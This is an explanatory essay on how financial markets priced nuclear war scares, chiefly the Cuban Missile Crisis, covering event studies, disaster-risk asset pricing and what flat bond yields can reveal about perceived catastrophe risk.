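# How financial markets reacted to nuclear war scares and wartime threats to national survival

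## What a market price can and cannot say about a catastrophe

Stock and bond markets have traded through several episodes in which nuclear war, or the conquest of a whole country, looked possible, the best known being the Cuban Missile Crisis. On the evening of 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the United States had found Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He ordered a naval quarantine of the island and said he would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war. American stocks fell 2.63 per cent the next day. In *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, Finer (2021) compares that with a fall of 6.95 per cent on 28 May that year, and notes that yields on US government debt barely moved after the speech.

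People have drawn opposite lessons from the flat stock market during the Cuban missile crisis. Lars Christensen, an analyst at Danske Bank quoted in City A.M.'s *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, took it as a sign that the danger was smaller than historians suppose, since otherwise stocks would have dropped "like a stone". The journalist Dan McCrum, quoted in Burdekin and Siklos's *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (2022), concluded instead that the stock market is a poor measure of threats to human existence. The disagreement matters beyond the Cold War. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reason much as Christensen does, inferring from low interest rates that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. To choose between the two readings, we need some idea of what goes into a price.

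### Stocks, bonds and real interest rates

A stock, or share, is a slice of ownership in a company, with a claim on the dividends, the profits the company pays out, for as long as the company lasts. A bond is a tradable loan. The company or government that issues it promises fixed payments on fixed dates to whoever holds the bond on those dates. The US government's shortest bonds, Treasury bills, run for four weeks to a year.

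A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. Someone who pays $1,000 for a bond that will pay $1,050 in a year earns 5 per cent. If holders sell until the price drops to $990, the next buyer earns about 6.1 per cent, so the yield has risen by a little over 100 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Fear can also push yields down. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Do Bond Prices and Interest Rates Move in Opposite Directions?* (2023) recounts that when Covid-19 struck, worried investors bought government bonds in bulk as a safe place for their money, even at very low rates. If a Treasury yield stays put during a war scare, some frightened investors may therefore be selling while others are buying.

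The real interest rate is a bond's yield minus expected inflation, so a 5 per cent yield with 3 per cent expected inflation is a real rate of 2 per cent. Some governments now sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yields on these bonds measure the real rate fairly directly, but Chow and colleagues could find such data only from 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. For 1962, a researcher has to guess what inflation people expected, which is hard in a war scare because expected inflation and the real rate can both change in the same afternoon.

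Buying any of these assets is a bet, because the buyer pays now for returns that depend on what happens later. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if peace holds and $40 after a war that leaves some owners alive and their property rights intact. A buyer who puts the chance of war at 5 per cent, and who cares only about the average outcome, will pay 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $40 = $97. If news raises that estimate to 8 per cent, the price falls to $95.20.

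Working backwards from the price to the chance of war is much harder. An observer who sees only the $1.80 drop cannot tell that the chance of war is now 8 per cent, because the share would have fallen by the same amount if the chance had gone from 5 to 11 per cent and war would leave the share worth $70. Buyers also dislike large losses and will pay less than the average of the possible values, and the observer does not know how much less. The calculation also assumes that someone survives the war to collect the $40.

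### Isolating the effect of news

Prices move every day for all sorts of reasons, so researchers need a way to pick out the effect of one piece of news. The usual tool is the event study, which compares price changes around a dated piece of news with the changes one would expect without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account, and its core is one subtraction:

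abnormal return = actual return − expected return

An airline's shares might move, on average, 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the whole market over the 120 trading days before a piece of news. If the market falls by 2 per cent on the day of the news, the airline's expected return is −2.4 per cent. If its shares actually fall by 3.5 per cent, the abnormal return is the difference, −1.1 per cent. That is unusual if the abnormal return typically varies by half a percentage point either side of zero on days without news, but if it typically varies by two points, the researcher cannot distinguish the fall from ordinary variation.

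The method can extract even a nuclear secret from share prices. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, who worked at the research institute RAND, wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but a colleague who knew would not tell him. Alchian looked up which companies produced the candidate metals and followed their shares. Only those of Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. He correctly concluded that the metal was lithium, and RAND suppressed his paper. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the lost study from old newspaper prices. The lithium stock gained 28 per cent in March 1954, the month of the first American test with lithium fuel, while the Dow Jones index of large companies gained 2.3 per cent. Over the year the stock gained 461 per cent. The timing only loosely matches Alchian's recollection that most of the rise came in the autumn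 before the test, when Newhard finds little movement. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, confirms the finding with stricter tests but reports that it depends somewhat on which earlier period is used to estimate the expected return.

Alchian could compare one small company with the rest of the market because his news concerned only that company. A threat of nuclear war affects every company at once, so the market index falls too, and a researcher who subtracts that fall removes most of the effect. EventStudyTools' *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events* treats this as the defining problem of such studies. Researchers can instead compare companies that stood to lose more with companies that stood to lose less, or compare the fall of the whole market with its movements on ordinary days.

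In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) measured the stock market's reaction to 49 political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987. They kept only events that led the front page of the *New York Times* and that its business pages credited with affecting investors, a filter that should have favoured large reactions. The S&P index of large American companies moved by 1.46 per cent, up or down, on these days, against 0.56 per cent on an average day. They also looked for news that could explain the fifty largest daily moves since 1946, and often found none. When the index fell 6.73 per cent on 3 September 1946, the *Times* could offer "no basic reason".

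So prices are noisy, and big news moves them less than one might think. The standard deviation of daily returns in the sample, a measure of their usual scatter, was 0.82 per cent. The drop on the Tuesday after Kennedy's speech was about three times that, which is large for one day but looks small beside a threat to most of the cities of North America.

### Only surprises count

If everyone expects a piece of news, the price reflects it before it arrives. MacKinlay shows how to handle this with 600 quarterly profit announcements by large American companies. He sorts them by how far each figure was from analysts' forecasts, so a company that reports high profits, just as predicted, counts as "no news".

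Nobody publishes the forecast for a war scare, which makes it hard to tell how much of the danger was already in prices. In the invented example above, the share loses $1.80 when the chance of war goes from 5 to 8 per cent. The first 5 per cent had already cost it $3, perhaps years earlier, and an event study of the day of the news would miss that loss. By October 1962 Americans had lived with Soviet nuclear weapons for thirteen years, and Finer allows that much of the danger may have been in prices before Kennedy spoke. At best, the fall on 23 October measures how much worse the speech made things look. Christensen's inference needs the total level of danger, which can't be worked out from one day's price change.

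### Efficient markets, and why they are hard to test

Inferring a belief from a price also assumes that the price reflects that belief. The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect public information, so traders cannot systematically beat the market. The modern form of the idea goes back to the economist Eugene Fama. In *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, Cochrane and Moskowitz explain it by competition. If there is a sign that an asset will be worth more tomorrow, traders rush to buy it today and bid the price up until it is no longer a bargain.

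Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, concedes that the extreme version of the efficient markets hypothesis, in which prices reflect all information, is "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it cost money. In the version he calls more sensible, prices reflect information only up to the point where acting on it stops being worth the cost. A trader who correctly foresees a nuclear exchange and sells everything the day before may never be able to spend the proceeds. If nobody gains by being right, the more sensible version gives no reason to expect the price to be right. But a trader who foresees only that other people are about to become frightened can sell early, buy back at a lower price and, if no war follows, spend the profit. Competition among traders should therefore make prices reflect the chance of a scare, even if it doesn't make them reflect the chance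 of a war.

Fama's deeper worry is the joint-hypothesis problem. Showing that a price is wrong requires knowing what the right price would have been, which takes a model of how investors value risky payments. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of the model. Fama told the podcaster Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that you can't call prices efficient "unless you take a stance on what the price should be". When prices differ from those the model predicts, the data alone cannot show whether the prices or the model are wrong.

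Fama thinks this problem affects event studies least, and for most purposes he seems to be right. Stocks that return 10 per cent a year return about 0.04 per cent on an average day, so researchers who use different models of expected returns will hardly differ over a single day. They can agree that the fall in stocks on 23 October 1962 was unusual.

Researchers disagree, however, about whether the fall was big enough. To judge that, they need to know the chance of war, the losses it would bring and how strongly investors dislike such losses, so the joint-hypothesis problem returns. Finer's model, for example, used opinion polls about nuclear war and did not fit the market's modest reaction under the usual assumptions. He could not choose between three explanations: investors underreacted, they minded risk less than finance researchers normally assume, or the polls were a poor guide to what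 investors believed.

### What makes an episode a good test

Some episodes are nonetheless far more informative than others, and four conditions do most of the sorting.

Market prices are a reliable guide to a danger only if the danger is public. Prices sometimes reflect secrets, as Alchian found, but not dependably, so calm prices reveal little about a danger that traders had not heard of. Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983 that coincided with real Soviet fear of a Western first strike, therefore cannot serve as a test, because the top-secret American review of that scare came out only in 2015, after what the National Security Archive (2015) describes as a 12-year fight.

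The danger also has to rise suddenly, or there is no "before" to compare with "after". The two main studies of 1962 disagree about whether it did. Burdekin and Siklos see the crisis mainly as the latest step in a quarrel that had been worsening since Fidel Castro took power in 1959, and they suggest that Cuban news may have contributed to the slump in stocks earlier in 1962. Finer treats Kennedy's speech as a sharp break and has some evidence that the news did not leak, since shares of companies based in the biggest cities, the most likely targets, did no worse than others on the day of the speech. Finer's view is the stronger one for measuring a jump. The slump is also weak evidence for an early Cuban effect, because Cutler and colleagues record that the *New York Times* blamed the slump's worst day on Kennedy's fight with the steel companies over prices.

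A market price can reflect a catastrophe only if the market is open and prices are free to move. When a gunman shot President Reagan on 30 March 1981, the New York Stock Exchange closed early with the S&P index down just 0.27 per cent, so that day's prices don't reflect any selling that might have followed that afternoon. Governments at war can shut exchanges for weeks or forbid sales below a set price.

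Finally, no other large news should arrive at the same time. American stocks rose 1.65 per cent on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bomb, but the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same day, and no statistical method can divide one day's return between the two events. The Cuban crisis presents a milder form of this problem. Finer finds that companies tied to war production did best after Kennedy's speech and sellers of consumer luxuries did worst, so investors were partly pricing a long military build-up rather than the destruction of cities.

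| Episode | Danger public? | Sudden rise? | Markets open and free? | Free of other large news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the Korean War, June 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a large conventional war had begun |
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | Yes | No: it built up over months | Yes | Partly |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | No | Not to investors | Yes | Does not arise |
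| Poland and France, 1939–40 | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Yes | Partly | Outside Russia | No: sanctions and energy prices |

Cuba is the clearest case, which is why researchers have studied it most carefully. The Korean row shows why the last column matters. Stocks fell 5.38 per cent on the first trading day after the invasion, twice the Cuban fall, but investors were reacting to a war already under way as well as to the chance of a nuclear one.

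Poland and France do badly in the table but still deserve attention because the feared event happened there. Both countries fell to Germany, yet each country's main stock index had dropped by less than 25 per cent from its earlier peak, according to figures Burdekin and Siklos cite.

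## Theory: how stocks and bonds should respond to a risk of mass death

Whether a fall of 25 per cent in Poland, or of 2.63 per cent in New York, was small relative to the danger depends on how prices should respond when people think they may soon die. The same rise in the chance of nuclear war can raise government bond yields, lower them or leave them unchanged, depending on how many people the war would kill and how poor it would leave the survivors.

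### The saver's choice

A household can spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. An extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists usually write its value as C^(−γ), where C is the household's consumption and γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike proportional losses. With γ = 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much.

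The household is also impatient, and discounts next year at a rate ρ. If its consumption grows at a rate g, a dollar next year is worth e^(−ρ − γg) of a dollar today, and the household is content with its plans when

(1 + r) × e^(−ρ − γg) = 1

If the left side is above 1, the household gains by lending more, and if it is below 1, by spending more. A whole economy can't spend next year's output today, though, so when everyone wants to spend sooner, the interest rate has to rise until people are willing to wait. Taking logarithms gives the approximation that economists call the Ramsey rule, here in the notation of Chow and colleagues:

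r = ρ + σg

σ measures how strongly people want to keep consumption smooth over time. In the simplest models it equals γ. With ρ = 1 per cent, σ = 2 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the real interest rate is 5 per cent.

If there is also a constant hazard rate h, the chance per year that everyone dies, the rule becomes r = ρ + h + σg. A repayment after extinction is worthless to the household, so it multiplies the value of next year's dollar by e^(−h), its chance of surviving the year. For a ten-year bond, the chance of survival is e^(−10h). Multiplying the bond's price by that factor adds h to its annual yield. The same calculation applies at every maturity, so an extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year adds one percentage point to all yields.

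In this model, fear of extinction has the same effect as impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that economists have derived the same form of discounting from an individual's own risk of death and from the risk of extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) finds the same effect in models where households cannot borrow freely and in models with overlapping generations. It holds even if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', although the growth term then drops out.

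### When some people survive

Most imaginable wars, nuclear ones included, would leave survivors, and survivors can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose that with a chance of p per year a war kills a fraction d of the population and cuts everyone else's consumption to a share b of what it was. An investor who does not know which group they will fall into has a chance of 1 − d of living to collect on a bond. If they do live, they are poor, and each dollar is worth b^(−γ) times what it was worth in peacetime. The interest rate then shifts by about

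p[1 − (1 − d)b^(−γ)]

Take p = 1 per cent, b = 0.5 and γ = 2, so that a survivor values a dollar four times as much as before:

- If the war kills everyone, the rate rises by 1 percentage point.
- If it kills nobody, the rate falls by 3 points, because 1 − 4 = −3.
- If it kills 75 per cent, the quarter who live value a dollar four times as much, and the rate does not move at all.

The 3-point fall comes from precautionary saving, the extra saving people do when they fear being poorer later. The formula is a special case of Finer's equation for bill yields. It assumes that investors care nothing for their heirs and that the government pays its debts in full after the war.

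The break-even death toll is 1 − b^γ, so it depends heavily on risk aversion. With b still at 0.5, it is 50 per cent for γ = 1 and 87.5 per cent for γ = 3. Finance researchers commonly use values of γ from 2 to 5. In their models, a war that halved survivors' consumption would have to kill at least three-quarters of the population before fear of it raised interest rates.

Investors may also have more than one kind of war in mind. Suppose that news adds three percentage points to the yearly chance of extinction and one point to the yearly chance of a war that halves consumption but kills few people. The first change would raise the interest rate by three points and the second would lower it by three, so bond yields would not move even though the yearly chance of catastrophe had risen by four points.

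In 1988 Thomas Rietz proposed that the fear of rare economic collapses keeps interest rates low. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott objected that nuclear war must have been more likely before the Cuban Missile Crisis than after it, yet real interest rates had not moved as Rietz's theory implied. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, replied that they had confused two dangers. In his model, a higher risk of a disaster after which "the world goes on" lowers interest rates, while a higher risk of the world ending raises them. A change in the risk of nuclear war combines the two, so its net effect is ambiguous. With risk aversion of γ = 3 and a disaster that halves output, each percentage point of disaster risk lowers the interest rate by 7 points, and each percentage point of extinction risk raises it by 1.

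Barro's reply is correct, but it defends the theory in a way that makes yields less useful as evidence. If fear of nuclear war can move yields in either direction, flat yields in October 1962 are not evidence against the theory or evidence that investors thought the danger was small.

Comparing different assets recovers some of the lost information. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that extinction would make all later payments worthless. The ratio between the prices of two payments due on the same date therefore depends only on what investors expect if people survive. On 23 October 1962 stocks fell by 2.63 per cent. If a one-off chance of extinction had been the whole cause, ten-year government bonds would have lost about as much, and their yield would have risen by about 27 basis points. Yields barely moved, so there must have been another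 cause. The simplest candidate is a change in what investors expected for an economy that survived.

### A crisis that lasts for weeks

The calculations so far, except the last one, assume that the danger stays the same every year, but the acute phase of the Cuban missile crisis ended within a week of Kennedy's speech. Suppose instead that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of dying out within the next four weeks, and that the danger then disappears. Every bond that matures at the end of those four weeks or later loses 1 per cent of its price. Because yields are annual rates, that loss raises the yield on a ten-year bond by about 10 basis points, and the yield on a four-week bill, which has a thirteenth of a year to run, by about 13 percentage points.

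The table compares this with a lasting danger, and with a one-off 1 per cent chance of a war that kills nobody but permanently halves consumption (with γ = 2). The figures are percentage-point changes in yield.

| Time to maturity | Extinction, 1% every year | Extinction, one-off 1% | Halved consumption, one-off 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | +1 | +13 | −38 |
| 1 year | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| 10 years | +1 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
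| 30 years | +1 | +0.03 | −0.10 |

The effects of a short crisis should thus be easiest to find in the shortest bills, but the theory describes those yields worst. The figure of −38 is impossible in practice, because it would mean paying about $103 for a bill that returns $100 four weeks later, and holding cash would be better. The figure of +13 is implausible if the central bank keeps overnight loans available at 3 per cent, because banks can borrow at that rate and buy bills that yield 16 per cent until the gap has nearly closed. Chow and colleagues restrict their tests to long-term rates because short-term ones behave so differently, which is sensible for a danger that lasts decades. For a crisis that lasts weeks, this leaves an effect of only 10 basis points, which is easy to lose among ordinary movements.

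Default and inflation weaken the precautionary effect at every maturity, because it relies on bonds that still pay after the disaster. In big wars they often haven't, at least in real terms. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected returns on short-term government debt from countries whose economies shrank sharply. During the Great Depression this debt earned 7.5 per cent a year after inflation, while stocks lost 15.3 per cent. During the Second World War, mostly because of inflation, it lost 18.0 per cent a year, which was more than stocks lost. If investors expect a bond to keep only half of its real value after a war, the 3-point fall in the example above shrinks to 1 point. If they expect it to keep a quarter, there is no fall.

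Expected inflation can also hide a change in the real rate. Barro finds that in most large American wars before Vietnam, ordinary interest rates changed little while expected inflation rose, so real rates fell. The same could happen in a war scare even if Treasury yields don't move. And if frightened foreigners rush into Treasury bonds, as investors did when Covid-19 struck, yields can fall even though Americans' expectations have not changed.

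### Why stocks could go either way

The theory of how stocks respond to disasters grew out of attempts to explain why stocks return so much more than government bills. In the large rich economies, the long-run gap has been about 7 percentage points a year. Mehra and Prescott showed in 1985 that the standard model could explain almost none of it. With risk aversion of γ = 4, Barro's version of the model produces a gap of 0.16 points and a real return on bills of 12.7 per cent, while the actual return on bills since the 1950s has been below 2 per cent. Rietz proposed that investors demand a high return on stocks because they fear a crash that has seldom happened.

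Many economists doubted that disasters were common or severe enough to explain the gap between returns on stocks and bills, so Barro counted them. He found 60 falls of 15 per cent or more in output per person among 35 countries during the twentieth century, a chance of 1.7 per cent per country per year. The average fall was 29 per cent and the worst was 64 per cent. When he put these figures into the model, the predicted return on bills dropped to 3.5 per cent and the predicted gap widened to 3.6 percentage points, or 5.4 points for companies with a normal amount of debt.

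It is tempting to conclude that a greater risk of disaster must lower stock prices. In Barro's model it raises them, provided γ is above 1. The reason is visible in a small extension of the bond formula. Suppose that after the disaster companies can pay only a share s of their former dividends. A one-off chance p of disaster then changes the price of stocks by about

p[(1 − d)b^(−γ)s − 1]

If a disaster halves both dividends and consumption (s = 0.5) but kills nobody, and γ = 2, each surviving dollar of dividends is worth four times as much. Half of the dollars survive, so a 1 per cent chance of disaster raises stock prices by 1 per cent. With γ = 1 prices do not move, and with γ = 0.5 they fall by 0.3 per cent. Barro explains that frightened people want to swap stocks for something safer, but they also want to save more in every asset because the future looks worse. When γ is above 1, the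 desire to save has the larger effect, so stock prices rise. In his 2006 calibration, a permanent rise in the yearly risk of disaster from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent nearly doubles the price-earnings ratio, the price of stocks relative to company profits, from 19.6 to 37.

Barro knew that the historical record contradicted this prediction. American price-earnings ratios fell early in both world wars and were very low in the first year of the Korean War. To account for this, he assumes that war can raise the chances of both a survivable disaster and a total loss, whether by extinction or by confiscation, which have the same effect on prices in his model. If the yearly chance of a survivable disaster rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent and that of a total loss from 0 to 2.5 per cent, the real interest rate falls from 2.6 to 1.8 per cent and the price-earnings ratio from 24.7 to 19.4. Both changes are in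 the right direction, but he chose two unobserved probabilities to match two known facts, which is a weak test of the model. He says himself that independent estimates of both probabilities would be needed.

There are other ways to get stocks to fall:

- **Deaths.** In the case where 75 per cent die and bond yields stay still, a 1 per cent chance of war takes 0.5 per cent off stocks. Falling stocks and flat yields were also the pattern on 23 October 1962, though many other stories fit it.
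- **Ruined companies.** If nobody dies but companies can pay only a tenth of their former dividends, stocks fall by 0.6 per cent.
- **A local danger.** Barro notes that if a country's investors trade freely with the rest of the world, a disaster that threatens only that country lowers its stock prices whatever the value of γ. The rest of the world has no reason to save more, so nothing offsets the expected loss of dividends. This case suits a small country facing invasion better than it suits a war between superpowers.

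Later models more easily produce a fall in stock prices when the risk of disaster rises. Gabaix's *Variable Rare Disasters* lets the amount that an asset would lose in a disaster change over time, so stocks can drop because investors expect a deeper loss, even if they think a disaster is no more likely. Jessica Wachter's 2013 model lets the probability of disaster change instead. It also separates dislike of risk from the wish for smooth consumption, which Barro describes with the single number γ, and makes dividends fall further than consumption in a disaster. In her model, a higher probability of disaster lowers stock prices.

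### Betting on the end of the world

The formulas also depend on competition among traders to keep prices in line with what people believe. Economists call the reasons why informed traders may be unable or unwilling to correct a wrong price "limits to arbitrage", and extinction is an unusually clear one. Suppose a trader puts the chance of extinction this month at 5 per cent, when bond prices imply that it is zero. Four-week bills look overpriced to her, so she could borrow some and sell them. But if extinction occurs, she will not be alive to benefit, and if it does not, she will have to repay the bills in full, with interest. She therefore has no financial reason to make the trade, even if her estimate is correct.

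An investor's position is only somewhat better if a war leaves survivors. She could buy options contracts that pay out if stocks crash, but Finer observes that perhaps no one would honour them if New York and Chicago were destroyed.

A trader can still profit by betting that other investors will come to fear extinction. If investors come to believe in a lasting extinction hazard of 1 per cent a year, yields rise by one percentage point, and a ten-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses almost 10 per cent of its price. A trader who sold the bond short beforehand would gain roughly that much. Chow and colleagues recommend a bet of this kind to anyone who thinks that interest rates are too low given the dangers of AI. But investors have to become afraid well before the catastrophe for the trader to benefit. A missile crisis might allow a few days for this, and a mistaken launch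 about half an hour.

Chow and colleagues also answer the argument that bets on mass death are uncollectable. They point out that a pessimist can instead borrow, or save less, and spend the money while there is time. The derivation of r = ρ + h + σg supports this reply, because it relies only on households choosing when to spend and doesn't require anyone to collect a payout. If enough people acted on their fear, lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise.

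A household gains little by adjusting its spending to a small risk that the world will end. Suppose a household spends $3,000 a month, expects to live for decades and has γ = 1, leaving aside interest and impatience. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the world will end when this month does, the household should spend 1 per cent more this month, or $30. It gains only about 15 cents' worth of benefit compared with ignoring the danger, and few people would study Soviet intentions for so little. If the chance is 50 per cent, the household should double its spending, and the benefit is worth about $580. For small risks the gain grows with the square of the danger, so the spending channel is a strong reason to expect high interest rates when most people think the end is likely, but a weak one when they think it is a remote possibility. Whether real households saved less when they feared nuclear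 war is a question for surveys and savings data.

Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates would respond even if ordinary consumers ignored the danger, as long as financial markets foresaw it. That is convincing for an economic boom, because traders who foresee one will be alive to collect their profits. Traders who foresee extinction, like everyone else, can only spend their money sooner or hope that other people become afraid early enough for their trades to make money they can still use.

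## The Cuban Missile Crisis in stock, bond and commodity prices

Histories of the crisis usually cover the thirteen days from 16 October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers first showed him the evidence of missile sites, to 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Investors learned of the missiles only from Kennedy's speech on the evening of 22 October, and the naval quarantine of Cuba lasted until 20 November. Finer therefore dates the crisis from the speech to the lifting of the quarantine. The table follows his dates, with a few additions from Burdekin and Siklos's chronology.

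| Date (1962) | Event | Markets |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 21 and Monday 22 October | Talk of a blockade leaks to the press | Stocks drop early on Monday, then recover part of the loss |
| Monday 22 October, 7 p.m. | Kennedy's speech | Closed |
| Tuesday 23 October | First trading after the speech | US stocks −2.63%; four-week bill yield down half a basis point |
| Wednesday 24 October | News of a letter in which Khrushchev says he will not act rashly | Stocks rebound in a late burst of buying |
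| Thursday 25 October | Treasury offers to refinance $11 billion of debt | Stocks slip in quieter trading |
| Sunday 28 October | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal of the missiles | Closed; a lasting rise in stocks begins on Monday |
| Thursday 8 November | Pentagon publishes photographs of the missiles' removal | Stocks rise over the following days, and the press gives the removal some of the credit |
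| Tuesday 20 November, 6 p.m. | Kennedy lifts the quarantine | S&P index up more than 2% over the week |

The Federal Reserve (1962), the American central bank, noted "very active trading" in that last week, which the S&P index ended at 61.54.

### How far stocks fell

The 2.63 per cent figure is the average return on American stocks, weighted by company size. In Burdekin and Siklos's list of the largest daily falls in the S&P index between 1960 and 1965, only three days were worse: 28 May and 4 June 1962, during that spring's slump, and the day of Kennedy's assassination in 1963. According to Time magazine, the crisis set off more reaction than any international political event since the Korean War. The magazine reported that the Dow lost 10.54 points on the Tuesday, its biggest drop in four months, and that the selling spread to London, Frankfurt, Tokyo and Johannesburg.

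Later writers give very different figures for the same weeks. *The Cuban missile crisis never happened*, the Market Monetarist blog post that sets out Christensen's case, reports that the S&P index "flatlined" over the thirteen days. The Billfold's *The Stock Market Isn't Worried About Nuclear War* (2017) quotes Spencer Jakab of the *Wall Street Journal*, who puts the Dow's loss at less than 1 per cent for the week. McCrum reports a drop of about 7 per cent, "mostly recovered by the time Khrushchev blinked".

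The figures differ mainly because they cover different dates. McCrum's 7 per cent presumably runs from a high earlier in October to the low point after the speech. Jakab compares one Friday with the next, so Wednesday's rebound cancels most of the losses of Monday and Tuesday. Because the crisis ended peacefully, prices before and after it should be roughly the same. The reaction of investors is visible in the days between, when stocks, gold and commodities all moved sharply in the directions one would expect if people were frightened.

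Christensen still has a point about Friday, 26 October. By the close that day the Dow had made up most of its loss, yet Khrushchev did not give way until Sunday. It is hard to see why investors would have paid nearly as much for shares as they had a week earlier if they had thought nuclear war a serious possibility that afternoon.

But the public news had improved since Tuesday, and investors could not see the secret developments that made the crisis more dangerous. On Friday 26 October, Kennedy told his advisers that he doubted diplomacy would work, and he ordered preparations for a civil government in Cuba after an American invasion. Even he did not know the full danger, because American intelligence estimated that there were 10,000 Soviet troops on the island when there were 43,000, and had not discovered that they had battlefield nuclear weapons. On Saturday 27 October, with the stock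 exchange closed, a Soviet submarine captain who believed he was under attack ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Friday's prices are decent evidence that the crisis did not terrify investors who read the newspapers, but very poor evidence for Christensen's further suggestion that the history books exaggerate the danger.

Reporters at the time disagreed about the mood. The *Economist* ran a report headed "Well short of panic", while a *New York Times* article of 18 November recalled that "frenzied investors created a near-panic as they rushed to sell". A one-day fall of 2.63 per cent fits the *Economist*'s description better. Traders have since drawn a lesson from the recovery. Ma (2025), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis has a lesson for today's stock market*, reports that the strategist Tom Lee offered the market's path in 1962 as a possible template for how investors would respond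 to President Trump's tariffs. The lesson is limited because traders could only have learned it from a crisis that ended well.

### Bonds barely moved

The yield on four-week Treasury bills fell by a negligible 0.52 basis points on 23 October. Robert Stone, who managed the Federal Reserve's trading in government securities, called the behaviour of the rest of the market "impressively calm" in *Federal Reserve Open Market Operations in 1962* (Stone, 1963). Bond prices fell only slightly after Kennedy's speech, and few investors sold.

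His figures support his claim. The yield on three-month Treasury bills stayed between 2.69 and 2.77 per cent throughout October. In early November the Treasury announced that it would sell an extra $1 billion of bills, and the yield jumped from 2.72 to 2.83 per cent. This routine announcement moved the yield by 11 basis points, more than its 8-point range during the month of the crisis.

Long-term lending carried on as well. The telephone company AT&T went ahead with a planned sale of $250 million of long-term bonds on 23 October, the morning after Kennedy's warning. The bonds sold at a yield of 4.30 per cent, only slightly above what dealers had expected before the crisis, and the sale improved sentiment across the market. If investors had come to believe that there was a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year from then on, the yield would have been about one percentage point higher.

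The US Treasury had the harder task of setting terms, in the middle of the crisis, for replacing about $11 billion of debt that was about to fall due. *Treasury to Refund $11 Billion of Securities* (1962), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York circular announcing the offer, is dated 25 October. Investors outside the government and the Federal Reserve held $7.2 billion of the old securities and could exchange them for new ones lasting about one, three or nine years. They put $2.3 billion into the nine-year bonds and only about $1 billion into the one-year certificates. They left about 7 per cent of their holdings unexchanged, as in the Treasury's similar operation in May. This result is less impressive than the AT&T sale because, according to Stone, the crisis atmosphere was already fading when investors responded.

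Official policy may partly explain why yields stayed so steady, especially on short-term bills. In 1962 the United States was trying to stop short-term rates from falling, so that investors would not move their money to London for a better return. The Federal Reserve sometimes sold bills to do this, and during the crisis it took particular care to keep the money market steady. If frightened investors had rushed to buy bills, official sales might have absorbed part of the demand. But Stone says that the crisis required no unusual operations and that the authorities never set a rigid floor under rates. Official policy could have hidden a small movement in yields, but probably not one of several percentage points.

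A change in banking rules makes it harder to measure the crisis's effect on long-term bonds. On 18 October, four days before the speech, the Federal Reserve announced that banks could hold smaller reserves against savings deposits. Some newspapers took this as a turn towards easier credit, and bond prices rose. The crisis then pushed prices down, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. Stone thought the crisis overshadowed everything else that week, but the two effects cannot be separated from the evidence in his report. By 9 November the average yield on long-term Treasury bonds was 3.85 per cent, down from 3.92 per cent in late September.

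Burdekin and Siklos look instead at term spreads, the gaps between yields on longer and shorter government securities. In daily data, these gaps rose sharply on some days during the crisis, especially the gap between ten-year and six-month yields. That gap narrowed sharply once the crisis passed, but the gap between ten-year and five-year yields did not. They suggest that the narrowing reflected a fall in political uncertainty. Stone's account points to a more ordinary explanation. The Treasury was selling more bills, and by 26 November the six-month yield was 16 basis points higher than in late October. A rise in six-month yields narrows the gap with ten-year yields whatever investors think about war, and it doesn't affect the gap between ten-year and five-year yields, which fits the data.

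### Gold, sugar and copper

The Adam Smith Institute's *Was there really a Cuban Missile Crisis?* repeats Christensen's argument and asks why investors didn't rush to put all their money into gold. Some did rush to buy it. *Time* reported that speculators in Asia and Europe hurried to swap their currencies for bullion on 23 October, and that gold in London reached $35.175 an ounce, its highest price of the year. The price had almost no room to rise because the United States sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce, and central banks intervened in London to keep the market price close to that. The rise to half a per cent above $35 is therefore evidence of demand for gold, but it doesn't measure how strong that demand was.

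Commodity prices were freer to move. Speculators who expected shortages pushed up the prices of futures (contracts for later delivery) in sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton. On 24 October the *New York Times* ran the headline "Futures market soars with crisis". Burdekin and Siklos collected the paper's daily commodity price indices and found that the overall index jumped on the day of the speech and the day after, mostly because food and other farm products rose, and then drifted down. They left commodities out of their statistical tests because the figures are missing from the end of November until March 1963.

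The jump in futures fits fear of a long military build-up or a conventional war better than fear of annihilation, because people who buy copper for delivery in the spring expect factories to be running and contracts to hold. The pattern of gains and losses across industries, which Finer studied in detail, also fits this explanation. Higher commodity prices might also mean that expected inflation rose while real interest rates fell, leaving bond yields steady, but a two-day jump in food prices is weak evidence about inflation over ten years.

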